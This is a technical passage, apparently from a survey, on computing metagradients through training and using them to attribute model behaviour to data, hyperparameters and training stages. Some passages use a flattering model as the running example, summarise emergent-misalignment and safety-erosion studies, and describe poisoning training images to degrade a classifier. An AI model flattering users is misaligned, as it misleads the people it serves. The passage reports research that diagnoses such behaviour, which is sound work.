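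Smoothing is useful for finding a good setting, but a smoothed derivative describes how a neighborhood of training runs would respond on average, rather than how the particular run being explained would respond.

### Hidden sensitivity in pretraining

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured how much language-model training amplifies small differences. They trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they continued training twice on identical batches. One run started from the saved state, and the other from the same state with a little random noise added to the weights or to one of Adam's two running averages.

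At step 2,000, they changed the weights by $10^{-5}$ of their overall size. After 200 more steps, the two models disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. Only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical, even though both models always chose the most likely token. The same change at step 4,000 had much less effect:

| Measure | From step 2,000 | From step 4,000 |
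|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two updates after 200 steps, relative to their size | 0.960 | 0.039 |
| Changed answers to 200 questions about physical common sense | 28 | 0 |
| Different top predictions after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1% to 1.5% |
| Identical generated texts after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |

The validation loss hardly showed any of this. In the longer continuations, it differed by at most 0.06 nats between the two copies. Many predictions are near-ties between two tokens, and changing the winner of a near-tie barely affects the loss. Accuracy on the 200 questions also stayed at 56.0%, because as many answers became correct as became wrong.

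The most worrying result for metagradients is that noise of $10^{-6}$ and noise of $10^{-4}$ in the weights led to similar separations after 200 steps, averaged over checkpoints. If the response were linear, the separations would have differed a hundredfold. So a derivative can't predict what happens to individual weights or updates after changes of this size, at least through the sensitive parts of training.

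Noise in Adam's running averages had about as much effect as noise in the weights. This is another reason to include all three parts of the state in the adjoint.

The effect was much smaller in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, which Liu and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps. The two copies disagreed on only about 2.3% of top predictions after either 200 or 1,000 steps, and around 65% of the generated texts stayed identical. Liu and colleagues describe this as the same pattern as in the smaller model, which seems to overstate the similarity, although some OLMo-1B checkpoints were more sensitive than others. We can't tell from one continuation of one larger model whether its size, data or training settings made it more stable.

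Liu and colleagues also propose a score for finding sensitive checkpoints without continuing the training. It resembles a Lyapunov exponent but measures only how strongly one local step responds to a change, so they treat it as a way to rank checkpoints. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated more strongly with the difference between updates after 200 steps (0.984) than the score did (0.640). This fits the role of $\eta h$ above, and it means that a developer can learn much about which checkpoints are sensitive from the learning-rate schedule.

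Liu and colleagues made training less sensitive by reducing the learning rate and damping Adam's updates during the sensitive periods. Disagreement after the noise at step 2,000 fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, but validation loss rose by 0.11 nats. They didn't test whether these changes make metagradients more accurate.

### Activations with a kink

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and this can give an exact derivative the wrong sign even when nothing explodes.

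Li, Zhou and Yan (2026), in *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, show this with a single weight and the loss

$$L(x)=\tfrac12(x-4)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+3\big)^2.$$

While the weight $x$ is negative, only the first term has a gradient, which pulls $x$ toward 4. Once $x$ is positive, the second term pulls it back, and the two terms together pull it toward 0.5, so the weight's speed drops from 4 to 1 at zero. Training starts at about −1.7 and takes 204 steps with a learning rate of 1/204, and the weight becomes positive at step 72. The measurement is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ at the end of training.

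Li and colleagues then moved the starting weight up or down by about 0.0015 and compared the two results:

| Method | Change in the measurement per unit of change in the start |
|---|---|
| Two actual runs | +0.751 |
| Exact derivative of the training run | −0.122 |
| Derivative of the continuous-time version | −0.031 |
| Predicting the step at which the ReLU switches on | +0.752 |

Both derivatives favor the higher start, but the lower start gives a better result. From the lower start, the weight becomes positive at step 73 instead of 72, so it gets one extra step at the faster speed. That more than makes up for starting further back.

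The two derivatives still differ when the steps are smaller. As the learning rate shrinks and the number of steps grows, the path of the weight approaches the continuous path. But by my calculation from their formulas, the exact derivative of the final weight with respect to its starting value approaches 0.193, while the derivative for the continuous path is 0.048. The exact derivative is computed with the ReLU switching on at the same step as before, so it leaves out the shift in switching time that the continuous derivative includes.

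Which prediction to use depends on the size of the change:

- If the change is too small to alter the step at which any ReLU switches, the exact derivative is right.
- If it is about as large as the movement in one training step, we need to predict the switching steps for each change separately. Li and colleagues give an example in which no single gradient works in every direction.
- If it is much larger than that but still small overall, the continuous derivative is right.

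This weakens the earlier argument for always using the discrete adjoint in training, because a developer may ask about a change large enough to move many switches. But the theory covers only a few well-separated switches, while a network has one possible switch for every ReLU on every training example.

Most current language models use smooth activations, which avoid the mathematical difficulty of a kink. But a smooth activation that bends sharply can still cause similar errors for changes large enough to cross the bend.

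### Measuring metasmoothness

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. They therefore looked for a way to predict which procedures would produce useful metagradients.

Their measure, *metasmoothness*, needs three training runs and no metagradient. Choose a direction $v$ in the space of metaparameters and a small distance $h$, then train with $z$, $z+hv$ and $z+2hv$. If $f$ is the resulting measurement, the first version is

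$$S=\frac{\big|f(z+2hv)-2f(z+hv)+f(z)\big|}{h^2}.$$

This is small if the second step along $v$ has nearly the same effect as the first. But it applies to only one measurement, and it is hard to know whether a value of, say, 200 is good or bad.

The second version uses the model's weights. Let $a_i$ be the change in weight $i$ from the first run to the second, and $b_i$ its change from the second to the third. Then

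$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_i |a_i+b_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\operatorname{sign}(b_i)}{\sum_i|a_i+b_i|}.$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. For three weights, it might look like this:

| Weight | First run | Second run | Third run | Same direction? | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.22 | yes | 0.22 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | yes | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | no | 0.02 |

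The score is $(0.22+0.10-0.02)/0.34=0.88$. If the three runs ended up as unrelated as runs with different seeds, the score would average about zero.

The score compares only the directions of the changes, so a weight that moves by 0.01 and then by 1 counts as perfectly smooth. It also tests only one direction from one starting point. Even so, it strongly predicted how far Engstrom and colleagues could change a model's validation loss by following metagradients.

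Ilyas and Engstrom explain why any method that adds up separate scores needs some smoothness. If doubling a small change in an example's weight doesn't roughly double the effect, such a method can't predict the results well. Gunn's stability assumption is a related requirement on higher-order effects. Influence functions may have the same problem as unrolling, since according to the Bergson documentation they also seem to work better when training is smooth.

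### Making training smoother

Engstrom and colleagues tried different training procedures for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, using small changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images as the metaparameters. Several modifications raised metasmoothness:

- They moved batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread over the batch, from after the activation to before it.
- They scaled down the output of the last layer. In one experiment they divided it by 10.
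- They made the network wider.
- They adjusted the batch size.

For that experiment, they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighboring values, so it has kinks like those of ReLU.

Dividing the outputs by 10 may help because it reduces curvature. The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian contains the Jacobian of the outputs twice, so it becomes 100 times smaller if the predicted probabilities stay about the same.

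Adam also needs the constant $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$, and the right value can be hard to find. In short windows, Lee and colleagues got infinite or undefined scores with $\epsilon_{\text{root}}=0$ and an LDS of 0.96 with $10^{-6}$. In full training runs with $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 after ordinary training. No value they tried both let the model learn and made the scores for the full run stable.

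Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler workaround. They trained for a few hundred steps first and treated the result as the starting point, which was enough to make the rest of the training smooth. The metagradient then can't measure the effect of the data from those first steps, or of choices such as the warmup schedule that act only during them.

Choosing a smooth training procedure seems to reduce accuracy only modestly for image classifiers. The most accurate procedures that Engstrom and colleagues tried weren't always smooth, but the smoothest were nearly as accurate. The experiments with $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ show that such a small reduction isn't guaranteed for language models.

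A bigger problem is that a developer usually wants to explain a model trained with the original procedure. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether findings carry over by using metagradients to corrupt 2.5% of a training set. The corrupted images lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78% under the smooth procedure and from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard one. Most of the damage carried over, but the images were optimized to have as large an effect as possible.

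Scores for ordinary data seem to carry over poorly from one set of training settings to another. Lee and colleagues compared short training windows that used identical blocks of text but different settings. When only the damping constant changed, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.02. A ranking of individual documents from a smoothed procedure therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to the original procedure, though a strong effect is still worth testing there.

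### Testing a metagradient

The following tests go roughly from checking the program to checking the conclusion. Each one can fail in a recognizable way.

1. **Compare forward mode with the adjoint.** Pick a random direction in the space of metaparameters and carry it through training with forward mode. The result should match the inner product of that direction with the metagradient to several digits. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the program, such as an adjoint that leaves out Adam's running averages. Recomputed states that differ from the original ones would also cause a mismatch, so it makes sense to run the training twice with no changes and check that the final weights are identical. Deng and colleagues found that rounding and nondeterminism contributed little to the total error in their experiments, but a long or chaotic run can amplify them. Agreement shows only that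 the calculation is right. For the logistic map, both methods correctly give a derivative of around $10^{15}$.

2. **Try finite differences at several sizes.** Retrain with nudges of different sizes in the same direction. In a good case, the estimates level off at the metagradient's value as the nudge shrinks, until rounding error takes over. If they keep growing or changing sign, as in the table for the logistic map, the run is probably chaotic or close to a cliff. If they level off at a different value, the cause may be a kink, or a mistake that the first test missed. The largest nudge that still gives the right answer should be at least as large as the change of interest.

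   To find out where in training the prediction breaks down, we can adapt a measure that Ni and Talnikar use for the layers of a network:

   $$\varepsilon_t=\frac{\|s_t^{\text{new}}-s_t^{\text{old}}-\psi v_t\|}{\|\psi v_t\|}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the size of the nudge and $v_t$ is the forward-mode derivative of the state. For small nudges, $\varepsilon_t$ is proportional to $\psi$. As $\varepsilon_t$ approaches 1, the error becomes as large as the predicted change. Ni and Talnikar found that checking only the final objective was less reliable, because a single number can look right by accident.

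3. **Measure metasmoothness.** Use a distance $h$ close to the size of the change of interest. A score near zero means that the weights respond erratically, so a better metagradient program won't help. The options are then to modify the training procedure, to go back through fewer steps and accept the resulting bias, or to retrain instead. If metasmoothness is high for both the weights and the measurement but the metagradient still disagrees with finite differences, the program is the likelier culprit.

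4. **Retrain with real changes.** Remove actual data or change an actual setting, and compare the results with the predictions. A failure here can look like the clipped scores of Lee and colleagues, which were finite but didn't reliably predict retraining. The predictions may also have the right order and the wrong size, or work for random deletions but not for the examples with the highest scores. The number of retrained models matters. With 12, unrelated rankings have a typical correlation of about 0.3 in either direction, and with 48 this falls to about 0.15. It is also worth including a cheap baseline on the same retrained models. In short windows, the gradient similarity at one checkpoint had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC, so the backward pass clearly earned its cost there.

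5. **Repeat the calculation with other seeds.** The scores can predict retraining well within each run and still disagree between runs. Lee and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.00 to 0.08 between the scores of individual blocks of text from different seeds. The derivative hasn't failed in that case, but a claim about which documents mattered applies only to the run it came from. Broader patterns can be more stable. In the same experiments, the kinds of data that contained the most influential blocks were much the same from run to run.

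## Attributing behavior to hyperparameters and training stages

A developer whose model flatters its users might suspect that the cause is the learning rate, the weight decay or an entire stage of training, such as fine-tuning. The backward pass directly estimates the effect of slightly changing the learning rate or weight decay. Leaving out a whole stage is a much larger change, so a derivative estimates its effect less reliably.

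### Derivatives for the learning rate and weight decay

Let $u_t$ be the update direction at step $t$. For plain gradient descent this is the batch gradient, and for Adam it is the rescaled running average. AdamW also shrinks every weight a little at each step, in proportion to a weight-decay coefficient $\kappa$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,(u_t+\kappa\theta_t).$$

A higher learning rate at step $t$ moves the weights further in the same direction and has no direct effect on Adam's running averages. Only the part of the adjoint that belongs to the weights therefore matters:

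$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\eta_t}=-\lambda^\theta_{t+1}(u_t+\kappa\theta_t).$$

Without weight decay, the derivative of $\phi$ with respect to one step's learning rate is minus the next adjoint times the update direction. If $\phi$ measures flattery and the derivative is positive, a slightly longer step at that point would have made the final model more flattering, even after all the later training. One backward pass gives this derivative for every step. Their sum is the derivative for increasing the learning rate by the same amount at every step. For a schedule's peak learning rate, we multiply each step's derivative by that step's fraction of the peak before summing.

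Raising $\kappa$ shifts the next weights by $-\eta_t\theta_t$ per unit, so

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\kappa}=-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\lambda^\theta_{t+1}\theta_t.$$

If each layer has its own coefficient, the sum for a layer uses only that layer's weights. Some optimizers add $\kappa\theta_t$ to the batch gradient instead. The decay then also passes through the running averages, and step $t$ contributes $q_t\theta_t$, where $q_t$ is again the derivative of the final measurement with respect to the batch gradient.

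In the example with two data sources, suppose we add a little weight decay to a run that had none. The first step contributes nothing to the derivative because the weight starts at zero, so decay has nothing to shrink. The last step contributes −0.043, and the contributions from all 20 steps add up to −0.304.

### Comparing hyperparameters with different units

The example now has three derivatives: 0.878 for the second source's share, 1.351 for the learning rate and −0.304 for weight decay. Their sizes aren't comparable, because each describes a change of one unit. That would be an absurd change for a learning rate of 0.1, and even more so for a typical fine-tuning rate of 0.00001. To compare them, we can multiply each derivative by a change that a developer might realistically have made:

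| Hyperparameter | Derivative | Change | Predicted effect | Effect after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second source's share | 0.878 | 0.5 to 0.6 | +0.088 | +0.088 |
| Learning rate | 1.351 | 0.10 to 0.12 | +0.027 | +0.022 |
| Weight decay | −0.304 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.030 | −0.029 |

The learning rate has the largest derivative but the smallest effect. The ranking by effect depends on the size of the change chosen for each hyperparameter, so anyone who reports the ranking should also report those changes. It is reasonable to base them on the range of values that developers of similar models use.

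Developers usually change learning rates by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so it makes more sense to use the derivative with respect to $\ln\eta$, which is $\eta\,d\phi/d\eta$. If the learning rate in the example is doubled, the ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.135 and the logarithmic one predicts 0.094, but retraining gives only 0.055. Searches for a good learning rate often cover a factor of ten or more, which is too far to extrapolate from any derivative.

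Retraining or forward mode is usually better when there are only a few hyperparameters. Retraining also lets researchers measure how any behavior changed, including a judge's verdict on free-form answers. The backward pass becomes worthwhile when there are hundreds or thousands of hyperparameters, such as a learning rate for every step or a weight decay for every layer.

### Tuning a learning-rate schedule

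Engstrom and colleagues tested learning-rate derivatives by using them to design a schedule for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They started from a flat schedule, defined by evenly spaced keypoints, and computed the metagradient of the validation loss. They then moved each keypoint by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the loss, and repeated this 50 times.

The resulting schedule matched the best one from a grid search over more than 1,000 schedules. The grid contained *one-cycle* schedules, in which the learning rate rises to a peak and then falls, and varied the starting, peak and final rates and the time of the peak. Both schedules were chosen using 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images and compared on the other 10%, with results averaged over five new seeds.

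Each metagradient takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 50 steps take as much as 150 to 250 runs. That is less than the grid search, but the grid's runs can happen in parallel, while each metagradient step has to wait for the previous one. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method for small numbers of hyperparameters, but suggest trying it on larger, less-studied sets, such as separate learning rates for each layer of a language model.

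The experiment is also only partial evidence for attribution, because each update used just the sign of the derivative and not its size.

Earlier work also aimed to reduce a loss. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) used reversible training to tune thousands of hyperparameters on small networks, including learning rates for individual steps. Micaelli and Storkey (2021) used forward-mode differentiation over long training runs and averaged the derivatives of neighboring steps.

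*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) presents a method for tuning hyperparameters during a single training run. The method adapts the Neumann series to the optimizer's update rule, so it covers learning rates and momentum as well as terms in the loss. Every 10 batches, it adjusts the hyperparameters by looking back five steps, using the current weights in place of the earlier ones. Training this way took two to three times as long as ordinary training, even with a separate learning rate for every weight.

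Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that such a short look-back risks short-horizon bias. The horizon also mattered in a later search over learning-rate schedules. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) compared 4,842 schedules that could only hold the rate constant or lower it, using a language model with 121 million weights. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a long one. Runs that began with the same schedule shared checkpoints, which kept the search under 7,000 GPU-hours.

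### Linking hyperparameters to specific behaviors

Few if any published studies use a derivative through training to attribute a specific behavior to a hyperparameter. Even simple comparisons between training settings were rare until recently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) noted that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate and the optimizer affect the decline in safety during fine-tuning. The evidence since then comes from retraining models with different settings.

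Forgetting is the clearest case of a behavior traced to hyperparameters. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that much of the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning came from the choice of hyperparameters. Several earlier papers had attributed it to training models on answers they didn't generate themselves. When a model with 7 billion weights was fine-tuned to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batch size reduced its score on the new task by only 1.03 percentage points compared with more aggressive settings, while its average score on earlier abilities was 9.27 points higher.

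That comparison changes two hyperparameters at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. In a wider set of runs, Joshi and colleagues chose the best batch size for each learning rate. Higher learning rates improved performance on the new task up to a point, but increased forgetting.

Lower learning rates also seem to protect safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on the data it had scored as riskiest. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, harmful requests succeeded 13.9% of the time, much less often than at higher rates. The model may simply have learned less from the data at the lower rate, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the lower rate is better at preserving safety.

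A fairer test compares runs that learned the fine-tuning data equally well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) made this comparison for *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using learning-rate schedules that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and better alignment. The largest alignment gap in such pairs shrank as they evaluated more answers, so most of the apparent advantage was probably noise. For this model and dataset, changing the schedule didn't prevent the misalignment without also reducing what the model learned.

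Metagradients could address the same question with two backward passes, one for the behavior and one for the fine-tuning loss. Let $b$ and $\ell$ be the resulting vectors of derivatives, after scaling each hyperparameter by a realistic change. The combination

$$b-\frac{b\cdot\ell}{\ell\cdot\ell}\,\ell$$

is the direction in which the behavior changes fastest while the loss, to first order, stays the same. If this vector is close to zero, small changes to these hyperparameters can't affect the behavior much without affecting the loss too.

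Any such result holds only near the original settings of the other hyperparameters. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining can eventually make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, and that a smaller fine-tuning learning rate can delay this. Part of the harm from a high fine-tuning learning rate may therefore depend on how long pretraining lasted. Hyperparameters also affect which data matter. Lee and colleagues found that their attribution rankings didn't carry over to a different batch size or optimizer.

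### What would have happened without one stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, attribute behavior to a whole stage at once. A stage $S$ can be any set of training steps, and its effect is

$$\tau_S=\phi(\theta_T)-\phi(\theta_T^{\,\text{without }S}),$$

where the second model comes from a run that skips every update in $S$ and carries out all the others. For the last stage, this needs no estimate, because the second model is just the checkpoint from before that stage. For earlier stages, the later updates would have started from different weights, so the method has to estimate how they would have turned out.

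Their estimator, the AA-Score, covers gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. The training state consists of the weights $\theta$ and a velocity $v$, which accumulates past gradients:

$$v_{k+1}=\mu v_k+g_k+\kappa\theta_k,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta_kv_{k+1}.$$

Skipping step $t$ leaves the state at $s_t$ instead of moving it to $s_{t+1}$, so the initial difference is exactly $s_{t+1}-s_t$. Each later step then transforms the difference between the two runs:

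$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta\theta_{k+1}\\ \delta v_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}I-\eta_k(H_k+\kappa I)&-\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\kappa I&\mu I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta\theta_k\\ \delta v_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is the Jacobian of one update. Momentum $\mu$ carries the velocity difference into later steps, weight decay acts like extra curvature, and the learning rate determines how strongly both affect the weights. For a whole stage, the estimator adds up the effects of its steps. In terms of the adjoint, the result is

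$$\hat\tau_S=\sum_{t\in S}\lambda_{t+1}(s_{t+1}-s_t).$$

One backward pass would give this for a single measurement. Zhang, Du and colleagues instead carry the differences forward to the final weights, so they can reuse the results for any measurement.

For plain gradient descent, each term equals $\eta_t\,\partial\phi/\partial\eta_t$, the predicted effect of that step's learning rate being $\eta_t$ instead of zero. Skipping a stage is therefore an extreme change to the schedule. (With momentum, the two differ slightly, because a step with a learning rate of zero would still update the velocity.)

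Such a large change can make the estimate much too small. In the two-source example, skipping either the first 10 or the last 10 steps lowers the final weight by 0.114, but the estimate is 0.068 in both cases. The estimate treats each skipped step as if the other nine were still there to compensate for it.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. This bound is therefore loosest for pretraining, which comes first and usually moves the weights furthest.

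They compared their estimates with actual retraining on three-stage runs, using a different part of the data in each stage. The baseline is the method of Wang, Song and colleagues, which assumes plain gradient descent:

| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | AA-Score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| | Baseline | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Online comments | AA-Score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
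| | Baseline | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | AA-Score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| | Baseline | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

These correlations across test examples show how well the method predicts which examples a stage helped or harmed. A method could do this well and still get the size of the effect wrong or rank the stages incorrectly. The retraining also reset the optimizer after the skipped stage, which isn't quite what the estimator assumes.

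The most practical experiments looked for spurious correlations. A classifier that learns to recognize blond hair may also learn to recognize gender, because the two are correlated in the celebrity photos. Zhang, Du and colleagues divided one training run into 10 stages and scored each by its effect on how well the hair classifier's output predicted gender. When they retrained without the two highest-scoring stages, the log-likelihood of the gender labels fell by 0.113. Skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

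They found the same pattern in a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, where the unwanted cue was the mention of a religious identity. Skipping stages shortens training, which could itself weaken an unwanted association, but this wouldn't explain why skipping the low-scoring stages strengthened it. The scores therefore seem to contain information about where the association came from.

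The intervention weakened the association without eliminating it, and Zhang, Du and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic tool rather than an automatic remedy. The method works less well when the cause is spread throughout training. In another test, the researchers poisoned some of a classifier's training images, and the affected batches were harder to identify from the scores when every batch contained some poisoned images. Applying the method to large language models would require a version for AdamW and a more efficient way to handle the curvature.

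### Dividing an output exactly

The effects of skipping different stages don't generally add up to the final model's behavior. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the model's output into parts that sum to that output.

They start with the change in the output $f$ over one step. This equals the movement of the weights multiplied by the average gradient of $f$ along the straight line between the old and new weights:

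$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t)=\Big[\int_0^1\nabla f\big(\theta_t+r(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)\,dr\Big](\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

For AdamW, the movement is a sum of rescaled gradients from individual training examples, including earlier examples still in the running average, plus a weight decay term. The product is also a sum over the model's individual weights. Adding up all the steps therefore divides the final output among training steps, examples and model components, with separate shares for weight decay and for the output before training.

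The division is exact except that the program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 100 points. This was enough for the parts to reproduce every classification by three small networks, including the wrong ones.

However, an exact division isn't a counterfactual prediction. It credits each step with the change that happened during that step and doesn't consider how later training would have responded to its absence. For the final weight in the two-source example, the approaches give:

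| Method | First 10 steps | Last 10 steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact division | 0.326 | 0.114 | 0.439 |
| Actual effect of skipping the stage | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.227 |
| Estimated effect of skipping the stage | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

The first 10 steps did move the weight by 0.326, but without them the last 10 would have moved it further than they did.

Weight decay's share is even further from its counterfactual effect. If we set $\kappa=0.1$ in the example and train until the weight settles at 0.455, each further step adds 0.0045 to the data's share and subtracts 0.0045 from weight decay's. After 1,000 steps, weight decay's share has fallen by another 4.5, although the model hasn't changed. Training without weight decay would have raised the final weight by only 0.045.

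Eichin and colleagues state that ExPLAIND is "not designed to provide causal explanations". They tested how well its data scores predict the results of retraining small image classifiers. The scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, but none of the methods did well. ExPLAIND's scores for model components were more useful. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% to 99% of a small network's weights preserved its accuracy about as well as an established method that retrains between removals.

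Eichin and colleagues mainly applied their method to *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. A small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 had memorized the training set by about step 800 and solved every test problem by step 1,939. The scores suggested that the middle layers learned a useful representation first, and the outer layers then adapted to it. To check this, they copied the trained attention layer and the linear layer after it into new networks with otherwise random weights. The new networks learned the general rule within 200 steps, which is better causal evidence than the scores.

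ExPLAIND also analyzes EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Only 37 checkpoints from the first phase of pretraining were available, so the analysis runs one new update from each and divides the resulting change in loss among the model's components. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. After that, the attention layers contributed more. Because these updates are isolated samples from a long run, they show which components were learning at each checkpoint but don't explain the finished model's behavior.

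## Attributing behavior to data mixtures and selecting data

A training set may contain a dozen sources and millions of examples. One backward pass gives a derivative for every example's weight, and adding these up within each source gives a derivative for that source. A developer can use these derivatives to find which source made a model flatter users more, or to choose better data for the next run.

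### From examples to shares

Developers usually describe a mixture by the share of the data that comes from each source. Changing a source's share from $p_k$ to $p_k'$ corresponds to multiplying its loss by $p_k'/p_k$, so dividing the sum of its examples' derivatives by $p_k$ gives the derivative for the share:

$$D_k=\frac{1}{p_k}\sum_{i\in k}\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}.$$

This is proportional to the average derivative of the source's examples, not their total.

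Shares add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. Moving a small share $\epsilon$ from source $j$ to source $k$ changes the measurement by

$$\epsilon\,(D_k-D_j).$$

Only differences between the $D_k$ matter, because adding the same number to every $D_k$ leaves this unchanged. The part shared by all sources is the effect of scaling the whole loss, which for plain gradient descent is the same as scaling the learning rate.

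We can illustrate this by adding a third source to the earlier two-source example. Source A pulls the weight toward 0, B toward 1 and C toward 2. With the shares below, the average pull is still toward 0.5, so training follows the same path as before and ends at 0.439.

| Source | Share | Sum over its examples | Derivative for its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.182 | −0.304 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.172 | +0.574 |
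| C | 0.1 | +0.145 | +1.453 |

B appears to matter more than C in the sums only because B is three times as large. Moving five percentage points of the mixture from A to C should raise the final weight by $0.05\times(1.453+0.304)=0.088$, while moving them from A to B should raise it by 0.044. Retraining gives exactly these increases, because this example is linear in the shares. The sums add up to 0.135, which is the earlier learning-rate derivative, 1.351, times the learning rate of 0.1.

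### Weighting a source and sampling it more often

These derivatives describe the effect of weighting a source's loss more heavily, not of drawing more documents from it. *FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two give the same expected training loss. With plain gradient descent, the average update is therefore also the same, although the noise differs.

With Adam, even the average update can differ. Suppose some of the model's weights get a gradient from only one source, such as the weights for words in a language that no other source contains. The source appears in a fraction $q$ of the batches and gives these weights a gradient $g$ each time. Adam's two running averages settle around $qg$ and $qg^2$, so the typical update is about

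$$\eta\,\frac{qg}{\sqrt{qg^2}}=\eta\sqrt q.$$

Doubling the source's loss doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the updates stay the same. Sampling the source twice as often replaces $q$ with $2q$, which makes the updates about 41% larger. The derivative for the loss weight would correctly be close to zero, but it would poorly predict the effect of sampling the source more often. The problem largely disappears if every batch contains the source in a fixed proportion.

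### Large changes and overlapping sources

Removing a whole source is usually too large a change for a derivative to predict accurately. Suppose the loss for source C has five times the curvature of the others. Training now ends at 0.883. Moving one percentage point from C to A lowers this value by 0.048, close to the predicted 0.047. But removing C and dividing its share between A and B in proportion to their sizes lowers it by 0.590, while the derivative predicts only 0.447.

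Real sources also have diminishing returns. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) varied the size of one domain's data at a time, from a third of the original to three times the original. Validation loss fell quickly as data was added, then more slowly. A derivative at the current size therefore tends to overstate the benefit of adding much more data and understate the harm of removing most of it.

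Overlap between sources makes this worse. Suppose a model states a fact correctly with probability $1-e^{-(a+b)}$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how much it learns about the fact from each of two sources, and both are 3. The derivative for each source is small because the model also learns the fact from the other, so the derivatives predict that removing one source lowers the probability by 0.007 and removing both lowers it by 0.015. The actual drops are 0.047 and 0.998.

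Complementary sources cause the opposite error. If a skill requires both sources and the measurement is the product $ab$, with $a=b=1$, the derivatives predict a drop of 2 from removing both. The real drop is 1, since losing either source is enough to lose the skill.

*TiKMiX* (2025) adjusts the data mixture during pretraining. To address this problem, it computes the influence of a whole group instead of adding up individual influences. But it defines group influence as a first derivative, evaluated at zero change. For a weight on the whole group's loss, this derivative equals the sum of the individual influences, so it also misses the interactions.

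### Selecting data by following the metagradient

Someone choosing training data can recompute the derivatives after each small change, so these errors matter less than they do in attribution. Engstrom and colleagues select data this way. They describe a dataset by a count for each candidate example, the number of copies that training will use, and start from a random selection. Counts are whole numbers and have no derivative, so each round uses a substitute:

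1. Train on the current selection as usual, except that at one late step, the batch loss gains a term $\sum_i z_i\ell_i$ covering every candidate, selected or not, with every $z_i$ set to zero.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss on some target examples with respect to each $z_i$.
3. Pick a random fraction of the candidates. Add a copy of each one whose derivative is negative, and remove a copy of each one whose derivative is positive, without going below zero.
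4. Train again on the new selection.

The method uses the effect of adding an example at one step to approximate the effect of adding it throughout training. This estimate is rough, but the update uses only its sign.

They tested the method on DataComp-small, a competition in which entrants choose training data from a shared pool of image-caption pairs from the web. Every entry uses the same procedure to train CLIP, and the score is an average over 38 tests. Their selection moved ahead of the previous best entry after only a few rounds, and finally beat it by about as much as that entry had beaten training on random data. The target examples came from spare data for the competition's own tests, such as the ImageNet training set, so they probably resembled the test examples closely.

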